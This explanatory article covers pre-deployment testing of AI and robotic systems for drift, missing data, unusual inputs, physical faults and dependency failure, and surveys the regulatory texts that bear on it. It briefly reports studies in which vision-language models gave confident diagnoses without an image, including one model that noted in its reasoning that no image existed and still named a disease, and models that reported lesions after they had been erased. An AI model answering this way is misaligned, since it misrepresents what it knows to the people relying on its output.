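# Testing AI and robotic systems before use for drift, missing data, unusual inputs, physical faults and dependency failure

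## What are the five failures, and what does it mean to test for them?

Testing an AI system for failure conditions means deliberately creating those conditions before the system is put into use and measuring how it responds. Makers of systems for drug factories, hospitals and public roads run these tests because the conditions will eventually occur. The five conditions are changes in the data, missing input, inputs unlike anything in the training data, broken physical parts, and outside services that stop responding. In a single test, called a challenge case, the testers create one of these conditions after deciding what the correct response is.

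In ordinary testing, by contrast, developers run the system on a sample of normal data and report an average, such as the share of correct answers. A system can have a high average and still behave very unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on each of four tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The researchers kept only questions that had already caused an error in some model, so the size of the gap will not carry over to other tasks.

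In a more physical example, Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) pointed a webcam at a laboratory robot's deck to check whether the operator had put each plate and rack in the right place (*A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*). Across three camera positions and two lighting conditions, 97.73% of the classifications were correct. But at one camera position, the software misidentified an aluminium block in all 25 frames under one lighting condition and identified it correctly in all 25 under the other. Nearly all the remaining errors came from one tip rack under one other combination of camera position and lighting. Comparing the two lighting conditions alone would not have revealed these failures, because their averages were 97.68% and 97.77%.

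### An invented inspection cell

This example and its figures are invented. A robotic cell in a drug plant inspects 10,000 filled vials a day. Cameras photograph each vial, a scale measures its fill weight, and the cell fetches the settings for the current product from a plant database. A static model, whose parameters don't change during use, then classifies the vial as accept, reject or undecided. A robot arm removes the rejects, and a person looks at the undecided vials. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft guideline on AI in medicines manufacturing, also assumes a static model for critical tasks and mentions the option of an "undecided" output. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, still had the draft under review in July 2026.

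The cell shares two difficulties with real inspection systems of this sort. First, defects are scarce and varied. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) notes that developers sometimes have no examples of defects when they design the system. The paper's detector, which was tried on ampoules and vials, learns from normal images only. Second, good product often looks imperfect. On the line that *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) describes, ordinary handling makes bubbles in the liquid and leaves droplets above it.

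Developers divide their images into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters and validation data to compare versions and choose thresholds during development. They keep test data out of development and use them to estimate how the final model performs. If all three parts come from the same weeks of normal production, the test data contain no worn lamp or lost database connection, so a good result on them gives no information about either.

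Sensitivity is the share of defective vials that the model rejects, and specificity is the share of good vials that it accepts. Suppose 20 of the day's 10,000 vials are defective, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 99%. The model then catches 19 defective vials, misses one, and rejects about 100 good ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.8% it would get by accepting every vial.

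Both rates also depend on what counts as a defect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 0.541 when counting every cancer found within 39 months of the screen, and 0.913 when counting only the cancers found at screening.

### The five classes

**Drift** is a change over time or between sites, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It comes in several types, which call for different tests. The mammography team encountered drift after using 2016 data to set the system's threshold for recalling a woman. When they ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still ranked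 cancers above normal images about as well as before, but the threshold no longer fitted and the team had to change it.

**Missing data** means that an expected value, field, image or sensor stream is absent when the system must act. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three vision-language models, which take images and text together, to diagnose medical images that were never attached. One prompt described the patient only as a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole" and falsely stated that one image was attached. Claude Opus 4.7 returned melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those 94, the model wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field, so software that reads only that field would have passed the diagnosis on. The same model refused every time when "mole" was changed to "lesion", so the 94% applies to only one wording, but it is still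 a strong reason to test several.

An **unusual input** is rare in, or absent from, the data used to build the model. *Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained at the drug company GSK to count bacterial colonies on culture plates from vaccine manufacturing. It reached a 99% detection rate, but did worse on plates with contamination, plastic artefacts or poor optical clarity.

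A **physical fault** is a defect in a sensor, a moving part, the power supply or the computing hardware. It can be as small as one input of a logic gate shorted to ground, so that the input reads 0 whatever signal arrives. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) works through this case.

**Dependency failure** is the failure of something outside the model that the system needs, such as a network, a database, a cloud service or another company's model. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of breakdowns in language-model services, describes two different breakdowns that give the caller the same "too many requests" error. In a retry storm, clients keep resending refused requests at the same moment, and spreading out the retries fixes the problem. In the other, the server fails to release slots it has finished using, and someone has to repair the server.

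### Where the classes overlap

The classes overlap because a cause in one can produce the symptoms of another. If the cell's scale loses power, the fault is physical, but its effect is that the model gets no weight reading. The illustrative cases below show that there are few distinct effects.

| What happens in the cell | Class, by cause | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier's glass is slightly greener | Drift | Every image differs a little from training |
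| The lamp wears out and dims | Physical fault | Every image differs a little from training |
| A vial leaves the scale before the reading settles | Missing data | No fill weight |
| The scale loses power | Physical fault | No fill weight |
| The plant database times out | Dependency failure | No product settings |
| A scrap of label sticks to the glass | Unusual input | One image unlike any in training |

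A lighting change like the one from the worn lamp can make a system worse at finding defects. A public set of industrial inspection images, MVTec AD 2, includes vials photographed under several lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one established method's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% when the test images mixed the lighting. Newer methods may hold up better. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) splits the results of two versions of a later detector by lighting condition. Under one altered condition, the versions lost 1.7 and 5.1 points on a scale that measures how well they separate good images from defective ones. Under overexposure, both gained slightly. The two papers use different scores and test splits, with few images per condition, so comparing their results does not measure progress. The results do suggest that a test needs to specify how the lighting changed.

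Classing cases by cause is useful even when the model receives the same input, mostly because the repair depends on the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an online shop where visits from younger users suddenly drop and a drift alarm goes off. The same alarm could have any of three causes. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a silent change in the data format may have corrupted the input, which calls for fixing the pipeline. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise records fault types, symptoms and root causes separately for 13,602 faults in 40 agent systems.

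The test, though, has to measure the effect, because that is what releases a bad vial. This also saves work, since one set of trials with the fill weight removed covers a dead scale, a cut cable and a vial that moved too soon, provided that each produces an empty field. But a failing scale may instead repeat its last reading for an hour, which is a wrong value and not a missing one, and only somebody who started from the list of causes would think to test for that. In Vohra's medical case, too, the image can go missing because a retrieval service failed or because an agent forwarded only the patient's description. The model may give the same answer either way, but different people would have to fix the problem.

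### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave three everyday words separate meanings. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error.

The shorted logic gate shows the difference. Its output should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. As long as the other input is 0, the output is correct and the fault lies dormant. When both inputs should be 1, the gate outputs 0, which is an error. A failure follows only if the wrong 0 changes the whole system's decision. In the cell, a cracked solder joint in the lamp is a fault, the dim image in memory is an error, and the acceptance of a chipped vial is a failure. If the vial in the dim image happens to be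 sound and the model accepts it, the error causes no failure, so a week without bad releases is weak evidence that nothing is broken.

Avižienis and colleagues add that one component's failure is a fault for the next component. When the database fails to respond, that is an external fault for the cell. So how a case is classified depends on where the testers draw the system's boundary, and they have to draw it before they start.

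Drift and unusual inputs fit this scheme less well, because they can occur without anything having broken. The gap in the model's training can still count as a dormant fault that the odd vial activates, since Avižienis and colleagues define activation as applying an input that makes a dormant fault active. Strictly speaking, then, the five "failures" are conditions that can lead to failure.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that standards do not all use the words this way. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary for software and systems engineering, an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that mistake appears in the software, so the error comes first. A supplier's test file may follow either order, so it is worth checking which one it uses.

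### From condition to outcome

Every challenge case follows the same chain: the condition is present, it affects the output, a detector signals it, a fallback takes over, and there is an outcome for the product or the person. In the lamp example, with illustrative numbers, the lamp dims by 30% and sensitivity drops from 95% to 80%. With 20 defective vials a day, the model now misses four instead of one. After 500 vials, a detector that compares image brightness with a reference raises an alarm. The cell stops, and a person inspects those 500 vials again. On average they contain one defective vial. There is a one in five chance that the model accepted it, and the second inspection should find it. Without the stop, the plant would release about four defective vials a day until somebody noticed.

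To measure how a condition affects the output, testers need the same case with and without it. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. Nine commercial models gave the correct answer on 83% to 89% of images that showed a lesion. After the researchers erased the lesion, the models still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. They also reported a lesion on 9% to 31% of images that had never contained one, so a general tendency to report lesions explains only part of the result.

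A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing has happened, or give no signal during a failure, which Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignalled failure. Unsignalled failures are more likely when a service has only partly failed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which concerns the tool servers that language-model agents call, adopts the term "gray failure" for degraded behaviour that goes undetected. In the cell, an example would be a database that responds promptly but returns yesterday's product settings.

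Deciding the correct response before the test matters most when testing a system's fallback. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer. GPT-4o ranks far below GPT-5 on accuracy, but it would have ranked above GPT-5 if the testers had specified "abstain" as the correct response.

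A fallback also needs to be able to change what the system does. At GSK, Mandal and colleagues send a plate to a human expert when a first model classifies it as unfit to count, or when two independent counts differ by more than 5%, and they hold the result until the expert has reviewed it. The deck checker from Qiu and colleagues displays a mismatch but doesn't prevent the operator from starting the run.

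## What do regulators ask to see before use?

The two regulatory texts with the most detail on testing AI before use were still drafts in late 2026. One covers medicines factories in Europe, and the other covers medical devices in the United States. Binding laws, such as the EU AI Act, give less detail. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but a company can usually take another approach if it shows that the approach meets the law. Standards come from technical bodies and are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. None of these texts sorts failures into the five classes, but most of the classes appear somewhere in them.

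### Medicines manufacturing: the draft Annex 22

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines, and inspectors check factories against it. The European Commission and PIC/S, a scheme through which medicines inspectorates align their rules, consulted on Annex 22 from July to October 2025. The annex covers AI models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial cell is a critical use because a wrong "accept" can send a defective vial to a patient.

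Under clause 3.1 of the PIC/S draft, an expert in the process takes responsibility for describing the data the model will receive. The description should include "all common and rare variations", the limitations, and any erroneous inputs that could occur. The company approves it before acceptance testing. Much of the rest depends on this description, because clause 5.1 calls for test data that cover the same input space. For example, the test set needs dim images if the cell's expert writes that the lamp dims with age. If the expert leaves that out, the company could satisfy the testing clauses without ever photographing a vial under a worn lamp.

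Clause 3.2 divides the input space into subgroups, for instance by site, equipment, material or type of defect. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where this would probably have helped. A drug company had built a tool that read reports of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When reviewers sorted a few months of results by site, they found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations as medium or low risk. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging, and some of its deviations should have been rated high risk. This is one consultant's account, without figures, but a test that reported results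 for each site separately would probably have caught the problem before use.

Under clause 5.2, the test set and each subgroup should be large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence", but the clause gives no minimum size. In the invented cell, a defect type that appears once a fortnight yields 26 examples a year. Under clause 5.6, the company should not fill the gap with artificially generated test data unless it can fully justify doing so.

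The expert also defines the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before the test starts (clause 4.2). The criteria may differ between subgroups. Under clause 4.3, they should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A plant that replaces human inspectors therefore has to know what share of defects they catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the inspectors catch 90% of all defective vials and 98% of cracked ones. A model that catches 95% of all defective vials but 92% of cracked ones would be better than the inspectors overall but worse at finding cracks. The draft doesn't specify which comparison counts, so the company has to choose one and justify the choice.

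Clause 6 is meant to keep the test data away from the developers. A company that splits off test data before training should hold them in one protected store, keep no copies elsewhere and log every access. Whether or not it splits the data this way, it should record how many times it has used them. A physical object used in training, such as a photographed vial, should not normally be used again in the final test. If a company is too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only when paired with a colleague who hasn't. If the model fails to meet a criterion, or the testers leave out some of the data, clause 7.3 requires an investigation and a written justification.

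Two further clauses concern individual decisions. Under clause 8, the system records which features of the input led to a decision, for example as a heat map over the image, and a reviewer checks that they were relevant. In the cell, this could show that the model rejected a chipped vial because of a droplet and missed the chip. Under clause 9, the system logs a confidence score where applicable, and the company considers having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. This is the closest the draft comes to a fallback for unusual inputs, and it works only if unusual images get low scores, which the testers would have to establish.

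The draft covers drift under a separate heading, "Operation". PIC/S asks the company to monitor whether inputs still fall within the input space and to define metrics for drift (clause 10.4). It also asks for regular performance checks, with a deteriorating light as the example (clause 10.3). These checks are meant to catch a worn lamp after release, but PIC/S does not ask the company to show beforehand that they would. Missing data fits only loosely under erroneous inputs, and no clause covers a database that times out.

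Annex 11, a companion text on computerised systems, goes further on suppliers. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector whose team is revising both annexes. Under the revised Annex 11, a company will be as responsible for a cloud service as for a system on its own premises. Alstrup described an inspection of a clinical trial system at a large drug company. The company had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances and never validated the system. The vendor refused to deal with auditors, and the product's approval was delayed by four months.

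### Are adaptive and generative models to stay out?

The PIC/S draft would exclude three kinds of model from critical uses: those that keep learning during use, those that may give different outputs for the same input, and generative AI, including large language models. Excluding models that keep learning makes testing simpler, because test results describe a model as it was when tested, and these models may soon change.

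Many in the industry objected. ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineering, asked regulators to allow all of these models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 public comments on the draft. McGhee gives 5,600, but that article is an unvetted summary of a talk, so the agency's count is safer to use. In May 2026 Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback favoured basing rules on risk and use rather than on the type of technology.

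According to McGhee, the drafting group was weighing three options for language models in critical uses: keeping the ban, allowing the models under human oversight, or allowing them behind technical guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs). Alstrup had doubts about human oversight because people become less vigilant when a system is usually right. A person had approved every mistake made by Bhandari's deviation tool, which supports this concern.

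EMA then reopened discussion of the exclusion at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its questions, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, cover failure in more depth than the draft does. The agency asked what stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on a guardrail, and what should happen when the guardrail fails. It also asked about dependency failure, specifically the risks when a guardrail runs on infrastructure the manufacturer doesn't control. Finally, it asked whether these systems should be kept out of some critical decisions regardless of the safeguards.

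Lifting the ban might not change much. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that language models would have trouble meeting the draft's other clauses. A company cannot prove that its test data are independent of a training corpus it has never seen. A model's explanation is generated after the answer, and its probabilities don't measure whether the answer is true. The first objection looks weaker than the other two, because clause 6.1 allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. For example, photographs of vials made last week can't be in the corpus of a model frozen last year.

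The clauses above may still change, because Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA had said in February that it expected publication by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, which comes before publication.

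### Medical devices in the United States

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guideline on what a maker should put in its marketing submission, the file it sends the agency before selling a device. The agency lists the guideline as a priority to complete in fiscal 2027. Its recommendations will not be binding even when final, but the underlying regulations, including those on quality systems, are.

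The maker first assesses the risk from hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", including those from user error, and then reduces any unacceptable risk. The assessment therefore covers physical faults, although the draft doesn't list which ones to test. The quoted phrase comes from a 1996 rule on device manufacturing, written long before the current generation of AI. The agency has separate guidance for devices that control a treatment automatically.

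FDA is more explicit than PIC/S about missing data. If losing an input could stop the device from producing a result, the labelling should explain the effect on performance. Developers may remove incomplete records from training data, but they should process test data only as the finished device would process real data. For example, if the device will have to work with hospital records that sometimes lack a patient's weight, testers can't drop the incomplete records to improve its score.

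For unusual inputs, the maker describes any quality checks the device runs on incoming data and how they fit the intended patients and setting. For drift, the maker should assess how the model holds up under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as far as the risk warrants. This assessment is closer to a challenge case than anything in Annex 22 because the maker does it before the device is sold. The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

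The advice on hospital sites has a similar purpose. Test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the training data, and FDA suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If a hospital photographs all its diseased patients with one instrument, a model trained on its data can learn to recognise the instrument. The model will then do well on new patients from the same hospital, because the instrument still indicates disease there. The error shows up only where the link between instrument and disease is different.

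FDA expects the maker to set the criteria for success and failure in advance, justify them on clinical grounds, explain the sample size and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The interval is the range of true values consistent with the results, so a wide one can show that a good score rests on few cases. FDA asks for less evidence on subgroups than PIC/S does in Annex 22, which calls for adequate confidence in the results for every subgroup. FDA expects enough patients in each subgroup for the result to be meaningful, but asks for full statistical power only when the maker makes a specific claim about that subgroup. This is easier to meet for rare conditions, but it leaves more uncertainty about how the system performs on them.

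When a clinician makes the final decision, the maker may need to test the person and the device together. In imaging, this usually means a study in which doctors read the same kind of cases with and without the AI. The submission should also explain any difference between the model version tested and the version to be sold. FDA encourages makers of models that update themselves to consult it early and points them to its guidance on change control plans, in which a maker describes modifications before making them.

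### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its obligations start at different times. Articles 9 and 15, which matter most for testing, are among the obligations for high-risk systems. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the latest start dates for the high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, makers are preparing for these articles but do not yet have to comply with them.

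Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes testing part of risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit its purpose. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. That wording is broad enough to cover all five failure classes, though it doesn't mention missing data or drift specifically. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because the wording is "may", a provider could argue that some other measure is enough. The instructions for use have to state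 the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it.

Neither article sets a threshold. European standards bodies were to supply the technical detail, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the part of the law that standard covers. Those standards were late, one of the reasons the Commission gave in November 2025 for proposing to postpone the obligations.

### Machines, road vehicles and aircraft

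Rules on physical faults are older and more concrete in sectors where a control failure can directly injure someone. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic not create a hazardous situation. It requires the same when the power supply or network connection is interrupted, which is one kind of dependency failure. For the vial cell, this means that the robot arm must not make a dangerous movement when the network drops. GMP covers whether the cell releases a bad vial at that moment.

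Standards set numerical limits for some of these duties. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, rates safety functions such as an emergency stop by the performance levels defined in ISO 13849. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. Engineers can estimate this probability from the failure rates of the components. The method does not apply to a neural network that misjudges an image, because the error does not come from a worn component.

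ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual obstacle. Engineers following it sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then test to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that few are left. The maker sets the acceptance criteria. Under UL 4600, which is also voluntary, the maker of an autonomous vehicle prepares a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600 lists many hazards and faults to consider but, like ISO 21448, has no general pass mark.

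UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers one narrow function: automated lane keeping. Here the regulators did write down numbers. When the system asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it may begin its emergency manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The original 2020 text also has a formula for another car that cuts into the lane. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car intrudes, is more than

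*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Below that, a crash may be unavoidable and doesn't count as a failure, provided the other conditions in the text hold. The approval authority also simulates a fault in at least one unit of the system and checks the response.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed provisions for consultation in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants should define the operational design domain, show that their data cover it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it during operation. This addresses unusual inputs more directly than most of the other texts do. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic system failure should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour or less. EASA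 has not turned this limit into a required error rate for neural networks, and no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate directly.

### Who should set the pass mark?

These regimes all require a maker to state what the system is for, identify what could go wrong, and produce evidence before release. Most of the texts on AI also call for the criteria to be set before the test. Apart from the lane-keeping rule, these texts don't specify how often the AI may be wrong, how large a change in the input it must handle, or how quickly it must detect a failure.

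At the February meeting with industry, EMA and the national regulators warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Even within one vial cell, a missed crack can let bacteria into an injection, while a missed scuff on the cap harms nobody. A single required sensitivity would be too lax for cracks or needlessly strict for scuffs. If models improve, a number in a regulation would also become outdated, and makers may do only enough to meet it.

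The maker sets its own pass mark. The expert who defines the criteria often works for the company and often knows from the validation data roughly what the model can achieve. Approving the criteria before the test stops the company from lowering the pass mark afterwards, but not from choosing an easy one at the start. An inspector can challenge the pass mark, but without a reference value, both sides can rely only on expert judgement.

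Clause 4.3 of Annex 22 partly answers this by tying the pass mark to the performance of the old process. That works where somebody has measured the old process, but this will seldom have been done for the five failure classes, so the clause is weakest there. For example, few plants know how well their human inspectors perform when the lamp has lost 30% of its brightness.

A middle course, in which regulators fix the method and leave most of the limits to the maker, seems better than either extreme. Regulators could specify which conditions every maker must test, at what confidence level, and how to measure the process being replaced. The lane-keeping rule suggests that regulators can also set the limits themselves when the task is narrow enough. Part of the industry might welcome this detail, since its associations asked EMA at the same meeting for templates, checklists and examples of evidence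 and validation.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Failure classes it addresses | Main evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 22 | Draft guidance at last report (November) | Unusual inputs; drift and lighting faults, mainly through monitoring in use | Approved criteria, independent test data, results by subgroup |
| FDA device guidance | Draft guidance | Faults, lost inputs, input quality, foreseeable changes | Risk file, multi-site tests, confidence intervals |
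| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law; high-risk duties not yet applicable | All five in general terms | Tests against thresholds the provider sets in advance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law; applies from 20 January 2027 | Physical faults, loss of power or network | Risk assessment, proof of safe control behaviour |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Unusual inputs and other hazards without a fault | Scenario tests against the maker's criteria |
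| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Broad lists of hazards and faults | Safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Law where countries apply it | Physical faults, failed handover to the driver | Approval tests with some fixed limits |
| EASA machine-learning guidance | Guidance; detailed provisions proposed in 2025 | Unusual inputs | Defined operating domain, data coverage, input monitoring |

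## How are challenge cases chosen and built?

Testers usually start from a possible harm and work back to a condition they can create. Under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a voluntary specification on testing AI, a team identifies the risks, estimates how serious and how likely each one is, and deals with the largest first. Testing is only one way to deal with a risk, and it can't make up for a team that doesn't know how to design such a system, for instance. The specification also adds two stages to ordinary software testing, one for data quality and one for the model on its own. Testers normally do both before connecting the model to the rest of the system.

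### From hazard to test

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the usual tool for listing what can go wrong. A group of experts lists a design's potential failures with their causes, effects and countermeasures. They then score each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. For the vial cell, part of the result might look like this (all scores are illustrative).

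| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp dims with age | 9 | 6 | 7 | 378 |
| Scale repeats its last reading | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Label scrap sticks to the glass | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Scale loses power | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Robot arm puts a reject among the accepted vials | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The two scale failures differ only in their detection scores, because an empty field is easier to notice than a plausible wrong weight. The bottom row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since the most serious failure ranks below a scrap of label. A team should therefore test the most serious failures even when their multiplied scores are low. The scores are also subjective. Language models can draft the analysis, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, notes that the models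 score inconsistently and that people have to check the result.

FMEA suits parts that break. System Theoretic Process Analysis may work better for a neural network, which can misjudge a vial when nothing has broken. This method starts from an action such as "release this vial" and looks for circumstances that would make it unsafe. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that machine-learning developers rarely use either method, partly because both take a lot of time and need experienced safety engineers. They propose using language models for some of the work, with people overseeing the critical steps.

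An entry such as "lamp dims with age" is still too vague to test. The testers have to specify the condition, its intensity, how long it lasts and how the system must respond. Under clause 7.2 of the draft Annex 22, PIC/S expects an approved plan before the test begins, with a script of every step and the method for calculating each metric. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, which covers AI in government, recommends tracing test cases back to requirements and risks, which reveals any risk that has no test.

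### Where the cases come from

Real rare events make the most convincing cases, but there are few of them. A plant's archive also contains only the events that somebody noticed, so a type of crack that every inspector missed won't be in it.

Testers can stage an event instead, by turning down the lamp or sticking a scrap of label on a vial. Staging uses the real camera and optics, but it takes up time on the line, and a crack that a technician makes with a tool may not look like one that forms in production.

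Altering stored data is much cheaper, and it allows an exact comparison of the same vial with and without the condition. But the alteration may be too simple. For example, halving every pixel value darkens a photograph, but a failing lamp also makes the picture noisier, and the camera may lengthen its exposure to compensate.

An alteration can also make the recorded correct answer wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music service that predicts which customers will leave. If recorded listening falls because customers are listening less, more of them will leave, and the correct answers change too. If it falls because a faulty database join has replaced their listening with zeros, they are as likely to stay as before. One method of estimating the model's performance assumes that the customers have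 changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate was off by 0.01 when they had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. So testers need to know which cause they are imitating before they edit any data.

Simulation is safe and repeatable, which matters for robots and cars, but a simulator includes only the physics someone built into it. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends documenting the simulator's assumptions and how well its results correspond to the real world.

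Synthetic data, such as pictures of cracked vials from an image generator, are the easiest to produce in bulk. But the generator learned from existing pictures of cracks, and nobody can confirm the label by inspecting a real vial. The draft Annex 22 discourages such data, whereas the Australian agency accepts a mix of real and synthetic data if testers understand the limits. Both positions make sense if testers use synthetic cases to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. If a model misses a synthetic crack, testers have good reason to look for a real one like it, but even a thousand detected synthetic cracks are weak evidence about how the model handles real ones. PIC/S doesn't define where altering data ends and generating them begins, so a company that darkens stored photographs should probably justify that as well.

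### How strong should the condition be?

A test at one intensity shows whether the system passes at that intensity, but not how close it is to failing. Testers can find the breaking point by raising the intensity in steps. Suppose the cell's sensitivity is 95% at full brightness, 94% when the lamp has dimmed by 10%, 93% at 20% and 80% at 30%. Sensitivity starts to drop sharply somewhere between 20% and 30%, so the plant should replace the lamp before it dims by more than 20%.

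Testing only the strongest setting saves time but can miss failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four open models 1,500 questions about photographs, then damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors. Each kind of damage had four strengths, which makes 400 combinations of photograph damage and question damage. The models passed some questions under each change applied alone and under all 25 combinations at maximum strength. Qwen2.5-VL still failed 14% of these questions under some other combination, and Qwen3-VL failed 11%.

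This doesn't mean that mild damage is worse than severe damage, because the maximum setting in their library is a different disturbance, not just a stronger one. A stronger typing error may fall on different letters, and a photograph may get brighter at one level and darker at the next. In the cell, testers can avoid much of this problem by dimming the lamp while keeping the same vials in the same positions. The Qwen models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have lower failure rates.

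### When nobody knows the correct answer

Establishing the correct output for every case is sometimes too expensive or impossible. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, instead checks a relation between two outputs. If inputs *x* and *y* are related in a specified way, then the system's outputs *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) must also be related in a specified way. For example, if *y* is the photograph *x* rotated by three degrees, the model must give the same output for both. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, testers can use a single relation to check any number of generated tests without labels. The plant could run this rotation test on every photograph in its archive.

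Passing is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A model that accepts every vial will pass the rotation test perfectly.

The relation also has to be true. Rotating the photograph leaves a crack visible, but turning the vial may hide the crack behind the label, in which case a different verdict is not an error. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening out relations that testers can run but that don't hold in the domain. It also allows verdicts other than pass and fail, such as "inconclusive". Wan and Wang did a similar check by having two people read 300 of the questions altered with typing errors, and the readers judged that all 300 had kept their meaning.

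Many relations need a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can determine the result. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. Changing "pick" to "grab", or adding an object away from the target, should leave the arm's path nearly the same. Moving the target should change the path by a similar distance. They made five altered versions of each of 1,864 successful runs. With a tolerance of 10 cm, 3,527 of the 9,320 altered runs broke a relation even though the robot completed its task. With 30 cm, only 882 did.

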